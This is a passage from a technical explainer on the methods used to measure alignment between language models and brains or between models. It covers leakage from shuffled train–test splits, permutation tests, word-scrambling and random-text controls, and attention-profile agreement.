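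These percentages don't measure how much of GPT2-XL's score is an artefact, because OASM also captures some variance that comes from the text. Sentences in one passage share a topic as well as a moment in time, and a shuffled split cannot separate the effect of topic from the effect of timing.

### What changes with contiguous splits

A contiguous split puts all the samples from a passage, sentence or story in either the training set or the test set. OASM then scores zero by construction, because the entries that describe a test passage were all 0 during training. GPT2-XL's score also fell, but Hadidi and colleagues found that it stayed significantly above OASM's on all three datasets.

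The remaining effect is small. In the two Pereira2018 experiments, Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT2-XL explained 3.2% and 3.7% of the variance, before correcting for noise in the recordings. On Blank2014, they found no brain region that GPT2-XL predicted significantly better than a constant did. The later positive result for that dataset comes from comparing scores across five people, so the lowest p-value the test can give is 1/32, or 0.031.

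Shuffled splits raise some scores more than others, so they can distort comparisons between models. In Pereira2018, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores were negatively correlated (−0.60 to −0.86, depending on how Hadidi and colleagues combined the token vectors). A researcher who used a shuffled split to find the most "brain-like" layer would have picked one that scored among the worst with a contiguous split.

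Hadidi and colleagues also compared how well models predict the next word with how well they predict brain activity. Among models that process context, they found no significant correlation between the two on any dataset with contiguous splits, but a significant one in 6 of 12 analyses with shuffled splits. With contiguous splits, models that read only the preceding words, such as GPT2-XL, also lost their consistent advantage over models that read in both directions.

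### Position and word rate

Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that models with random weights predicted brain activity surprisingly well, and suggested that the architecture itself might be brain-like. Hadidi and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, using a baseline built from each sample's position in its passage, sentence or story and, for the two functional MRI datasets, the number of words in the sample. With contiguous splits, this baseline accounted for over 98% of the variance that a random-weight GPT2-XL explained in each dataset. Adding the network to the baseline did not significantly improve predictions in any voxel, electrode or region.

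Feghhi and colleagues explain how an untrained network gets this information. GPT2-XL adds a fixed vector for each token position, so sentences at the same place in a passage get similar representations even when the weights are random. Its first layer also turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. When the token vectors of a sentence are summed, that positive part grows with every token, so the sum reflects the sentence's length.

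Position and word rate accounted for over 80% of the variance that the trained GPT2-XL explained in Fedorenko2016, and nearly all of it in Blank2014. In Pereira2018, the figure was over 85% once Hadidi and colleagues added static word embeddings (GloVe). The position signal may reflect comprehension, though, because activity at many electrodes in Fedorenko2016 rises over the course of a sentence as its meaning builds up. Simple baselines also have an advantage on small datasets, because a regression on the 1,600 activations in each layer overfits more easily than one on a handful of features.

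### How far the criticism reaches

Samuel Nastase, who works mainly with recordings of people listening to long stories, reviewed the 2025 preprint of this work, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, in *Open reviews* (2025). He accepts the case against shuffled splits but warns that readers may take it as a criticism of the whole field, and he lists many studies that already used contiguous splits or separate test stories. He adds that the three datasets are small and unusual, and that a study with about 100 people in each of two kinds of recording found the link with next-word prediction.

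The journal version limits its conclusions to the three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies with shuffled splits, only one of which clearly reported the shuffling. They also reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets and found shuffled splits in one, so the flaw was concentrated in one influential line of work.

The problem also occurs with larger datasets. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) compared the splits on recordings of 18 people who heard a 56-minute story and 49 people who heard *The Little Prince*, and shuffled splits gave substantially higher scores on both. In a separate comparison, on these two datasets and a third, language models predicted activity in the brain's language areas better than word rate or static embeddings did. That supports Nastase's defence, although word rate alone is a weaker baseline than word rate with position.

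The closest thing to a reply from the criticised group is *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), which has Schrimpf as a senior author. They cite Feghhi and colleagues and use a stricter test on Pereira2018, holding out whole topics. This halved the raw score of trained models and cut the score of random-weight models even more, but the random-weight models still reached about half the trained score. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this remaining score to the way these networks combine words across a context. However, holding out topics does not rule out an explanation based on sentence position and length, because every topic has first sentences and long sentences. They also found that attention (the mechanism that mixes information between tokens) gave the highest scores when combined with a position signal, which fits either explanation.

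### Splits and shuffles that respect the dependence

Both the score and the null distribution need correcting. To correct the score, the researcher divides the recording into blocks of time and tests on each block in turn after training on the others. Binhuraib and colleagues also discard samples next to each boundary, because functional MRI responses lag behind the text and spread over several seconds. These splits keep neighbouring samples together but leave less data for training.

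Holding out whole groups is stricter, and the choice of group determines what can be concluded from the score. Nastase mentions testing on separate stories, on words that never occur in training, and on other people's brains. For a probe of latitude, the group might be a continent. Each larger group removes another kind of information shared between the training and test sets but leaves fewer independent tests, so eight stories allow only eight. The regression may also fail because the training set contained nothing like the test topic. To limit this in Pereira2018, Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages but kept other passages on the same topics in the training set.

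The null distribution needs shuffles that keep the dependence intact. For the 12 sentences in four passages, the options are these:

| Shuffle | What the researcher does | What stays intact | Possible orders | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Shuffles all 12 recordings | Nothing about order or passage | 479,001,600 | Set by the number of shuffles |
| Within passages | Shuffles the three recordings of each passage among themselves | Which passage goes with which | 1,296 | 0.0008 |
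| Whole passages (block permutation) | Moves each passage's recordings as a unit | Order within each passage | 24 | 0.042 |
| Circular shift | Moves all recordings along by the same number of places and returns the end to the start | Order throughout, except at one join | 12 | 0.083 |

OASM's result depends heavily on the type of shuffle. Under a shuffled split, it would easily pass a free pairing shuffle, because that shuffle destroys the resemblance between neighbours on which its score depends. If the researcher instead moves whole passages of equal length, each passage receives another passage's set of vectors, which works equally well, so the score doesn't change and the p-value is 1.

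Shuffling sentences within passages, like shuffling captions within topics, tests whether the match goes beyond telling passages apart. The sentences within a passage must also be exchangeable, which they would not be if there were a drift across the passage.

A continuous recording isn't already divided into passages, so the researcher has to choose blocks longer than the time over which the signal stays correlated with itself. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but can be arranged in fewer orders. Circular shifts don't require choosing a block length, but a shift of one or two scans leaves the recording almost aligned with the text, so there are far fewer meaningfully different shifts than scans.

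A circular shift also assumes that the signal behaves the same way throughout. In the drift example, a shifted line has a sudden drop in the middle. With 100 scans, two unrelated lines that happen to rise together would still match more closely than any of the 99 shifted versions, giving a p-value of 0.01. Filtering out slow drifts helps, but Hadidi and colleagues also found position signals at the beginnings of stories. A shift would move those signals to the middle, so a model that tracked only position would pass. Nastase also suggests phase randomisation, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, keeps their strengths and randomises their timing. It can generate a practically unlimited number of null signals but, like a shift, it erases the position signal.

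Averaging neighbouring samples often reduces statistical power less than the drop in sample size suggests. When Hadidi and colleagues repeated their significance tests on averages over passages, sentences or 20-second blocks, the samples shrank from 627 to 168, from 416 to 52 and from 1,317 to 138. If errors in neighbouring samples are independent, averaging loses little precision, because an average of ten values varies less than a single value. Precision drops sharply only when neighbours share their errors, and in that case the larger sample made the results look more precise than they were.

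## Scrambling the words: what alignment survives without word order

A pairing shuffle can show that a match exceeds chance, but not what in the text produces it. To find out, a researcher can keep each caption with its own image and scramble the words before the language model reads them. If the score depends on what the sentences mean, it should fall. It usually does, but in published tests about half to nine tenths of the score remains, and both the drop and the remaining score are easy to misinterpret.

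### Five ways to scramble a caption

Here is an invented two-sentence caption, scrambled in five ways.

| Version | Text | What it keeps besides the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A dog chases a small boy. His sisters watch from a wall. | |
| Whole text | boy watch a wall his chases a sisters small from dog a | Vocabulary, length, word frequency |
| Within each sentence | small a boy chases dog a. wall from sisters a watch his. | The same, and which words share a sentence |
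| Three-word chunks (an n-gram shuffle) | from a wall a dog chases his sisters watch a small boy | The same as the whole-text shuffle, and short phrases |
| Sentence blocks | His sisters watch from a wall. A dog chases a small boy. | Everything except the order of the sentences |
| Word list | wall boy sisters small dog watch chases | Content words only |

The word list changes the word order and also drops function words such as "a" and "from". This shortens the text from twelve words to seven and leaves words that are rarer on average. Dropping the function words while keeping the rest in order would separate the two effects.

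Shuffling chunks can create a new meaning instead of removing the old one. The example contains "a dog chases his sisters", which is fluent and false. Shuffling sentence blocks mainly tests whether the order of events matters, and it doesn't change a one-sentence caption. Very short captions are hard to scramble. "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog", from the Wikipedia set, has only six orders, and all of them name a lighthouse and an island.

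Even a full shuffle leaves some grammar in place by chance. Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Language Re-generation*. They compared the links between each word and the word it depends on, such as "small" and "boy", in short transcribed sentences before and after scrambling. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.18 after a full shuffle and 0.36 when words moved only within windows of three words.

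After its words are scrambled, the caption about the dog is still paired with the picture of the dog, so its score should be above chance. A word scramble therefore doesn't give a chance level, unlike a pairing shuffle. A system that only averaged one fixed vector per word would score exactly the same on the scrambled captions as on the originals.

### When one of two language models reads scrambled text

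The clearest figures come from comparisons between language models. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They had a language model write 750 sentences of 18 to 35 words on everyday topics, with a paraphrase of each. A second language model checked that the paraphrases had not changed who did what to whom, or details such as negation, time and cause. They also used a scrambled version of each sentence, which kept all the words but dropped the punctuation, and a word list, which kept only content words and negations.

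For each sentence, Wu and Khosla averaged the token vectors in the next-to-last layer. They then used RSA to compare pairs of models, altering the text for only one model in each pair.

| Text read by the second model | RSA |
|---|---|
| Intact sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| Scrambled sentences | 0.22 |
| Word lists | 0.21 |

Paraphrasing lowered the score by 0.03 and scrambling lowered it by 0.25, although the scrambled sentences contain all the original words and the paraphrases do not. Shared vocabulary therefore cannot explain all of the original score. It could still explain much of the 0.22 that remained after scrambling, as could topic or sentence length, since scrambling preserves all three. Two other alignment measures, Procrustes and linear regression, ranked the versions in the same order but showed smaller drops for scrambled text and word lists.

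In the first layer, scrambled sentences aligned nearly as well as intact ones and better than paraphrases. Paraphrases overtook scrambled sentences within the early layers and moved closer to intact ones, while scrambled sentences fell further behind through the middle layers. Early layers thus seem to reflect mainly which words are present. Under RSA, word lists scored far below the other versions in the first layer, probably because function words make up a large part of the average there. In later layers, word lists stayed close to scrambled sentences.

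When only one model is given scrambled text, the score measures how much of the original arrangement remains, but when both are, it measures how far the models agree about the same scrambled text. For example, two models that sorted scrambled sentences purely by length would agree perfectly, even if this order had nothing to do with how they arrange intact sentences.

In a separate experiment, Wu and Khosla gave both models the same altered text. Word lists scored 0.38 and lists of made-up words scored 0.31, while intact sentences still scored highest. The word lists came from a different set of 750 sentences, written by people, so the rise from 0.21 to 0.38 does not isolate the effect of altering both models' text. The experiment does show that a score for alignment on scrambled text means little unless readers know which model or models received the scrambled text.

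### Scrambled captions and intact images

When a language model is compared with a vision model, only the language model receives words. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, took 1,000 photographs from the captioned collection MS-COCO. They cut each caption down to its nouns, or to its nouns and verbs, or scrambled all its words. Their main score came from a linear regression between the two models' vectors, which can predict image vectors from caption vectors or the reverse.

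In eight model pairs that combined DINOv2 with BLOOM or OpenLLaMA, none of the three changes significantly reduced how well captions predicted images. All three reduced how well images predicted captions, and scrambling reduced it most. The abstract overstates this result by describing alignment as collapsing when word order is scrambled, since the result held in only one direction. Further tests gave the claim more support. Scores fell in both directions with Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM language models, and they also fell under CKA.

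The direction of the regression matters because scrambling the captions changes the target only when images predict captions. In that case, random word order adds variation to the caption vectors that has nothing to do with the picture. No regression from images could predict that variation, so the score could fall even if the caption vectors still contained every fact about the scene. When captions predict images, the target stays the same, so a lower score means that scrambled captions provide less usable information about the picture.

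The ranking of the three changes fits this explanation. Scrambled captions scored lower than the nouns alone in their original order, even though a scrambled caption contains all the nouns and many other words. The lower score therefore can't be due to lost content, though added noise can explain it.

### Scrambled input and brain recordings

In the main brain studies, volunteers read the original text and only the language model is given the scrambled version. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT2-XL and the 627 sentences of Pereira2018 in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*. They fitted a regression on intact sentences to predict brain responses, tested it on altered versions of held-out sentences, and correlated its predictions with the measured responses.

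| Text given to GPT2-XL | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| One swap of neighbouring words | 0.32 |
| Three, five or seven such swaps | 0.29 |
| Related words moved far apart (two methods) | 0.28 and 0.30 |
| All words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Nouns only | 0.21 |
| Function words only | 0.06 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Random words | 0.03 |

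Reversing a sentence lowered the score by 0.08, while replacing its words with random ones lowered it by 0.32. Kauf and colleagues conclude that the meanings of the content words matter far more than syntax.

Their train–test split weakens this conclusion because it usually put sentences from the same passage in both sets, a flaw that Hadidi and colleagues criticised. A scrambled sentence still identifies its passage because it contains the same words, so the high scores may partly reflect passage and timing. One of Kauf and colleagues' own results supports this concern. When they fitted the regression on random word lists as well, and gave the model the preceding lists in the passage as context, random words scored unexpectedly high. Lists from one passage shared some of that context, which could therefore identify the passage without any meaningful text. Kauf and colleagues suspect that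 the context interacted with the split in an undesired way.

Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, used scrambling to separate several sources of brain alignment. Eight people had read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in a scanner, one word every half second. Merlin and Toneva gave three GPT-2 models the text in windows of 20 words, intact or scrambled, and divided the resulting change in alignment into three parts:

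Δ = Δ_word + Δ_next + Δ_other

Here Δ is the alignment with intact input minus the alignment with scrambled input. Its three parts come from information about individual words (Δ_word), the model's ability to predict the next word, and everything else, such as information that depends on several words together. Merlin and Toneva assume that word order does not affect word-level information, so Δ_word = 0.

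To remove the second part, they fine-tuned each model on other sections of the chapter. They chose a version whose next-word prediction suffered about as much from scrambling as the original model's did. Subtracting one contrast from the other then gives

Δ(tuned) − Δ(original) ≈ Δ_other(tuned) − Δ_other(original)

Suppose that scrambling lowers the original model's alignment from 0.10 to 0.08, a drop of 0.02, and the tuned model's from 0.12 to 0.07, a drop of 0.05. The 0.03 difference between the drops would come from neither individual words nor next-word prediction.

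Both kinds of model still aligned with the language areas after scrambling. For all three models, the final contrast was positive in two of those areas, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. Merlin and Toneva suggest that multi-word information is responsible. They had eight participants, who varied widely, and found it hard to reach statistical significance, so this is suggestive evidence at best. It also concerns only the improvement from fine-tuning, not all of the original alignment.

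The assumption about individual words is true of a word's meaning in isolation, which is how Merlin and Toneva define it, but is less certain for the vectors that enter the regression. GPT-2 computes each word's vector from the words before it, so the vector for "spell" may reflect a different sense when those words change. A window of 20 words covers ten seconds of reading, and only the last four appeared during the latest two-second scan, but after scrambling any of the 20 may come last. If the model's representation gives extra weight to recent words, this reordering also changes its word-level information.

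The subtraction also requires a linear relation between next-word prediction and brain alignment. Merlin and Toneva report a correlation of 0.61 between the two and acknowledge that the subtraction may not completely remove the effect of prediction.

### Meaning that survives scrambling

Scrambled text can still convey much of the original meaning, so a score that barely falls doesn't show that the match never depended on meaning. The scrambled caption in the first table still names a dog, a small boy, his sisters and a wall. Because dogs chase boys more often than the reverse, a reader could guess most of the scene. Alignment with a picture may require little more than this rough sense of the scene.

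A language model might also implicitly reconstruct the original sentence from the scrambled words. Kauf and colleagues raise this as an alternative explanation of their own results. If so, a high score on scrambled words would be compatible with the model representing the whole sentence.

The best-known evidence that models can repair damaged text comes from scrambling the letters within words. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters inside each word, turning "Jon Rahm won the" into "oJn amRh wno het". When they asked GPT-4 to restore the sentences, it reduced the number of edits still needed by 95%. When it answered questions about scrambled passages, it kept 87.8% of the advantage that intact passages gave over passages with random letters in place of the words. These results suggest only by analogy that models can reconstruct sentences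 whose words have been shuffled, because the words here stayed in their original order and could help GPT-4 identify one another.

Results for word order itself are more mixed. Mohammadi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on 100,000 pairs of scrambled and original sentences. After a full shuffle, the models restored about 23% of short sentences exactly, which is impressive because twelve different words have 479 million possible orders. They restored almost none of the literary sentences, which averaged 47 words, exactly, and often produced fluent English that differed from the original. Models without this fine-tuning might do worse, although GPT-2 is also much smaller than current models.

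Whole sentences are awkward test material because several orders may be valid, as with "dog chases boy" and "boy chases dog". Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, avoided this problem by using 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with one conventional order. They tested twelve models on all 23 wrong orders of each expression. Without written reasoning, the models restored between 12% and 31% of them, against about 4% for guessing. The models often explained an expression correctly but failed to put its characters in order, so poor unscrambling doesn't mean that the meaning is lost.

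Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason first raised its score from 20% to 62%. This matters for alignment studies because they take their vectors from a single pass over the text, with no written reasoning. A model that reads from left to right also computes the vectors for the first few words without using the rest of the sentence, so an average over all the words includes many vectors that could not reflect a reconstructed sentence. Complete reconstruction is unlikely to explain most of the surviving alignment, but partial recovery of the meaning could explain some of it.

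### Losses that may not come from meaning

A fall in the score is just as ambiguous. Scrambled text is unlike the training data, so it may put a model in an abnormal state, as random tokens can. The score would then fall even if word order contributed nothing to the original match.

In brain studies, this problem affects both the language model, which receives unfamiliar text, and the regression, which receives unfamiliar vectors. Kauf and colleagues checked the effect on the regression by fitting it on scrambled sentences as well as testing it on them. The pattern across conditions stayed broadly similar, with an average correlation of 0.84 between the different set-ups. Refitting the regression cannot solve the problem for the language model, because GPT2-XL was still trained on normal English.

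Kauf and colleagues also measured how surprising each altered text was, using the probability GPT2-XL gave to each successive word. Across conditions, larger increases in surprise went with larger drops in the brain score, with a correlation of 0.58 in magnitude. That fits the idea that strangeness lowers the score, but deleting words or replacing them with random ones also removes content.

Sentences that change meaning but remain ordinary English are more informative. Wu and Khosla used pairs such as "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president". For this test they compared model A's distances between intact sentences with model B's distances from intact to altered sentences:

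score = ρ[d(Aᵢ, Aⱼ), d(Bᵢ, B′ⱼ)]

where B′ⱼ is model B's vector for the altered sentence j, d is the distance between two vectors, and ρ is the rank correlation used in RSA. Swapping the roles barely changed the alignment. If the large drop after scrambling came mainly from losing track of who did what to whom, the swap should have lowered the score too.

However, the test is limited because the sentences differ in so many ways that swapping two people may hardly change the overall arrangement, even if both models represent the roles correctly.

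Changes to negation had a much larger effect. Edits such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle" lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18. Wu and Khosla take this as a sign that the shared arrangement reflects logical meaning and not only shared words. A simpler possibility is that both models just group sentences by whether they contain words like "nobody" and "no". Reversing the negation would then move each altered sentence into the opposite group, so pairs that were close would become distant and the score would fall. Wu and Khosla reply in part that the effect grows through the middle layers, which suggests more than a reaction to particular words.

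### Paraphrases and graded scrambles

If a score survives paraphrasing, the positive control, but drops under scrambling, it depends on more than the exact words. The drop could come from the loss of meaning or from the strangeness of the text, and a paraphrase can't show which because it keeps the meaning and reads normally. Role swaps and very light scrambles help separate the two. For example, swapping two adjacent words to turn "plants that produce pollen" into "plants produce that pollen" makes the text odd but leaves its meaning clear.

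In simplified form, the three explanations predict the following.

| If the score depends only on | Paraphrase | Swapped roles | One swap of neighbouring words | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The individual words | Falls | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| The meaning of the whole sentence | Stays | Falls | Stays | Falls |
| How ordinary the text is | Stays | Stays | Falls | Falls |

No published result matches any one row perfectly. Wu and Khosla's result is closest to the last row, since their scores changed little for paraphrases and role swaps but fell by half for full scrambles. The remaining half suggests that individual words or topics contribute too. Their figures are good evidence that alignment between language models involves more than a list of words, but weaker evidence that it involves sentence composition.

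The brain results of Kauf and colleagues look more like a mixture of the first and last rows. One harmless swap lowered the score by 0.03, more than a third of the loss from reversing the whole sentence. A paraphrase lowered it by 0.04, about as much as a moderate scramble, so by the standard set out earlier for positive controls, the scrambling result is poor evidence about sentence meaning.

If whole-sentence meaning drove the score, it should keep falling as more of the grammar disappears. In Kauf and colleagues' data, the score was 0.29 after three, five and seven swaps, and moving related words far apart lowered it no further. The human language areas behave differently. Kauf and colleagues cite earlier recordings in which those areas responded as strongly to scrambled sentences as to intact ones, as long as words that commonly occur together stayed close.

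A sharper experiment would control for how unusual the altered text is. For each sentence, a researcher could prepare two altered versions that the language model considers equally probable, one that preserves the meaning and one that destroys it. If the version that destroys the meaning lowered the score more, unfamiliarity could not explain the difference.

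## Random text: separating content from length, position and frequency

A scrambled caption still contains the words "dog", "boy" and "wall", so shuffling keeps the subject matter. Random text removes it, so any remaining score must come from something else, such as the length of the text or how common its tokens are. That remaining score can be large. When language models read strings of random tokens, one measure of where their attention goes still agreed across models at 0.60, compared with 0.83 on real text.

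### Five kinds of text about nothing

Researchers use the term "random text" for several different things. The table shows five of them, using the caption "A black dog runs under a blue sky". The caption and its version with swapped words come from *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026), and the other examples are invented.

| Kind | Example | What it shares with ordinary captions |
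|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random tokens | Quito ablish }} 418 hexane ünd verb ;; | Length, if matched |
| Random characters | q vbkxo dpw tsa eiruf m gh lzoq | Length, if matched, and the alphabet |
| Words drawn by frequency | of the was and in to for it | Length, if matched, and typical word frequencies |
| Swapped content words | A silver table jumps under a green sea | Length, function words and grammar |
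| Unrelated passage | The council will publish its budget next week | Everything except the link to the picture |

A string of tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary consists mostly of rare tokens, because most tokens in the vocabulary are rare in ordinary text. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and follows Zipf's law, with the r-th most common token appearing in proportion to 1/r. The 1,000 most common tokens then make up about 66% of ordinary text but only 2% of the random string.

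Drawing random words according to their frequency in real text matches that frequency without adding meaning. According to *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025), even a purely random process can produce a power-law distribution of tokens like that of real language. A model's ability to reproduce that distribution is therefore not, by itself, evidence of understanding.

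A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually breaks strings of random characters into very short fragments. A random string with as many characters as the caption therefore has more tokens, so a claim that the two have the same length needs to specify whether length is measured in characters or tokens.

Swapping content words keeps a text much closer to real captions. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* used a program to replace each noun, verb, adjective and numeral with another word of the same grammatical type where possible. Splitting a text into words and rejoining them can alter it slightly, so the study included a separate control for that step.

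An unrelated passage is the mildest replacement. If the passages are the other captions in the set, this control is the same as a pairing shuffle unless the researcher also matches each passage to the original caption's length.

### Matching length item by item

Because none of these texts describes the picture, they can score above chance when compared with a vision model only through properties copied from each caption, such as its length.

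Suppose real captions score 0.16, random text of one fixed length scores 0.01, and random text matched to each caption's length scores 0.05. A researcher who used only the fixed-length version would attribute the whole difference of 0.15 to content, although 0.04 of it could come from length.

Random text also has to preserve differences in word frequency between captions. Captions of sea snails contain rare Latin names, while captions of dogs mostly contain common words. Drawing every replacement from one overall frequency table erases that difference, so the researcher has to replace each word with one that is about equally common.

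It is also possible to leave the text alone and adjust for length statistically. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) did this in a brain study based on RSA. In simplified form, the regression was

D_brain = β₁D_model + β₂D_length + β₃D_other + error

where each D is a table of differences between items, and D_other stands for further controls, including an untrained network. This keeps the language model in its normal state. However, the regression removes only the part of the length effect that is proportional to the table of length differences, so a more complicated effect could remain.

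### Why two models agree on nonsense

Two language models given the same random text have more in common than the text's length. For example, the lists of made-up words that Wu and Khosla gave to both models still scored 0.31.

Position could contribute to such a score, because models process the first and last tokens of any text differently. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) shows how much positional information can matter, though it used brain recordings and ordinary language. The CKA between a language model and the participants' brains peaked at 0.61–0.87 in the final layers with positional information, but fell to 0.25–0.37 in layers 20 to 25 without it. Removing positional information also removes most of the model's access to word order, so the comparison doesn't separate the nuisance effect of position from its contribution to meaning.

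Models also share the tokens themselves, so two texts that both contain "418" may end up close together in both models, regardless of how "418" is used in each text. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain responses with plain counts of which tokens occurred in each description. The alignment between brain responses and token counts correlated at 0.78 with the brain alignment of the language models' first layers, and at 0.68 with the models' best brain alignment at any layer. The two kinds of alignment therefore tend to rise and fall together, but token counts don't necessarily account for 68% or 78% of the models' scores.

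Word frequency also affects agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) ranked common English words by frequency and compared language models with text-embedding models on 500 words at a time, using mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10. The models agreed more about frequent words, and the score fell roughly linearly as 1/√f rose, where f is the word's frequency.

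They attribute this to sampling noise. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a word that appears a quarter as often should have twice as much noise in its vector. The trend persisted when they used only words that were a single token in every model, and when they used only nouns, verbs or adjectives. The fit alone cannot prove that sampling noise is the cause, because other differences between common and rare words could also contribute.

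Uniformly random tokens are a biased control because they include far more rare tokens than real text does. Models may agree less about them for that reason, even if the lack of meaning makes no difference. Drawing words according to their frequency in real text avoids this particular problem.

### Attention on random tokens

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared language models by how they distribute attention. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer contains several attention heads. At each position in a text, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the token there and those before it. The weights determine how much each token contributes to the head's output at that position.

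For one head, the marginal attention of token s is the average weight it receives:

m_s = (1/n) Σₜ ω_s A_{s,t}

Here n is the number of tokens, A_{s,t} is the attention weight from position t to token s, and ω_s is the size of what the head passes on from token s. A simpler version sets ω_s to 1. Summing this score over all heads and dividing by the total gives each token's share of the model's attention.

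Position alone can make two models' attention shares agree. In a three-token text, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens gives the first token 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second position and 1/3 from the third, for an average of 0.61. The second token averages 0.28 and the third 0.11. Any two models with such heads would agree perfectly on any text, because more positions can attend to the earlier tokens. Maiorca and colleagues therefore converted the shares to ranks and subtracted the average for each of 50 stretches of the document before correlating the models.

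One study tested 67 models on 850 natural documents. On average, a model's profile had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the mean profile of the other models on the same document. The correlation was 0.02 when the mean profile came from a different document. This second comparison, a pairing shuffle, shows that the agreement depends on the particular text.

To examine whether the agreement between models depends on what the text means, Maiorca and colleagues used the simpler version of the measure and compared models that share a tokenizer. Among the Pythia models, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on shuffled words and 0.60 on random tokens. Agreement on shuffled characters was between 0.60 and 0.72.

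Models also agreed at 0.61 on generated documents in the full set of 67, using the original measure. Each document was one short sentence repeated, a random string of the four DNA letters, or rows of random symbols. The 0.61 is close to 0.60 only by coincidence, since the two figures come from different models, texts and versions of the measure.

The correlation between models is 0.60 on random text and 0.83 on real text, so most of the agreement remains when the text has no meaning. But the ratio, 72%, isn't the share of agreement on real text that is unrelated to meaning, because correlations aren't additive. Models may also agree for different reasons in the two cases, favouring unusual tokens in random text and grammatically important words in real text.

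Maiorca and colleagues call the differences below the shuffled-word condition provisional because the scrambled versions covered less text. They read at most 2,048 tokens of each document, and scrambled text uses more tokens for the same number of characters. They say this does not affect the ranking of real text above shuffled words. The precise value of 0.60 needs a rerun with matched lengths.

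Delimiters such as punctuation marks and spaces do not explain the agreement on natural documents, since leaving them out of the correlation raised it slightly, from 0.867 to 0.873. The punctuation was still in the models' input, though, so it could have influenced how much attention the neighbouring words received.

Frequency isn't the main explanation for natural text either. Maiorca and colleagues tried to predict the shared profile from position, word form, frequency, predictability and grammatical role. Together, these predictors reached a correlation of 0.52, well below the 0.88 typical of a single model. Grammatical role was the best single predictor, and leaving out frequency made little difference. Random tokens have no grammatical roles, so the agreement on them must have at least partly different causes.

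Training appears to be necessary for models' profiles to agree. Maiorca and colleagues followed one Pythia model from random weights to the end of training and compared its profile with those of four finished models from other families. Agreement was near zero until the model predicted text better than a bigram model, which uses only the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring tokens. By the end of training, it was 0.84. Profiles may therefore agree on random tokens because models process them in ways learned from real text. The evidence on training is thin because it comes from a single training run and 60 natural passages.

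### What similar predictions guarantee

Maiorca and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain why models agree. It concerns input sensitivity: how much the model's outputs change when the vector for one input token changes slightly. For token s, the share of total sensitivity is

j_s = Σₜ ‖J_{s,t}‖ / Σ_{s′,t} ‖J_{s′,t}‖

where J_{s,t} is the table of derivatives of the outputs at position t with respect to the vector of token s.

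The theorem starts from two models whose next-token scores differ by at most δ, both on the original text and after a small change to any one token's vector. If the change has size r, the two models' responses to it can differ by at most 2δ. Dividing by r gives a difference in sensitivity of at most 2δ/r. Because outputs don't change in a perfectly straight line, there is also an error of at most Mr, where M limits how fast the sensitivity itself can change. The best choice of r gives the bound

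η = min over r of (2δ/r + Mr)

With made-up values of δ = 0.01 and M = 0.02, the best r is 1 and η is 0.04.

The rest of the proof adds these errors up over the text. If j and j′ are the two models' lists of shares, then the sum of the absolute differences between them is at most

ε = (2/√c) · min over k of [kη + 2ψ(k)]

or 2, if that is smaller. The k most recent tokens each contribute at most η, ψ(k) limits the influence of tokens further back, and c is the least that any prediction depends on the latest token. The bound shrinks to zero as δ and M do, whatever the length of the text.

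The theorem doesn't require the text to be meaningful. It also applies to two models that respond to nonsense by predicting the same common tokens and continue to do so after small changes to the input. Maiorca and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't imply that models converge on the same meanings.

The theorem also covers only sensitivity, and the link between sensitivity and attention is empirical. In one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two had a rank correlation of 0.64 across 85 documents. Across 26 pairs of models, those with more similar predictions also had more similar sensitivity by an approximate measure (the prediction gap and agreement had a correlation of −0.88). These results fit the theorem but don't establish that real models meet its assumptions everywhere.

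### Longer prompts and the few-shot control

Length can also mislead researchers who study a single model. A few-shot prompt places worked examples, called demonstrations, before the question. Demonstrations usually raise accuracy but sometimes lower it. The distortion hypothesis, as Ovcharov (2026) calls it in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, is that demonstrations lower accuracy by pushing the model's representation away from the right answer. If so, models whose representations move further should do worse.

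Demonstrations also made the prompts five to eight times as long. To separate the two effects, Ovcharov ran each question alone, with demonstrations, and with random text of the same length in their place. The measurements were

shift_few = 1 − cos(h_zero, h_few)

shift_random = 1 − cos(h_zero, h_random)

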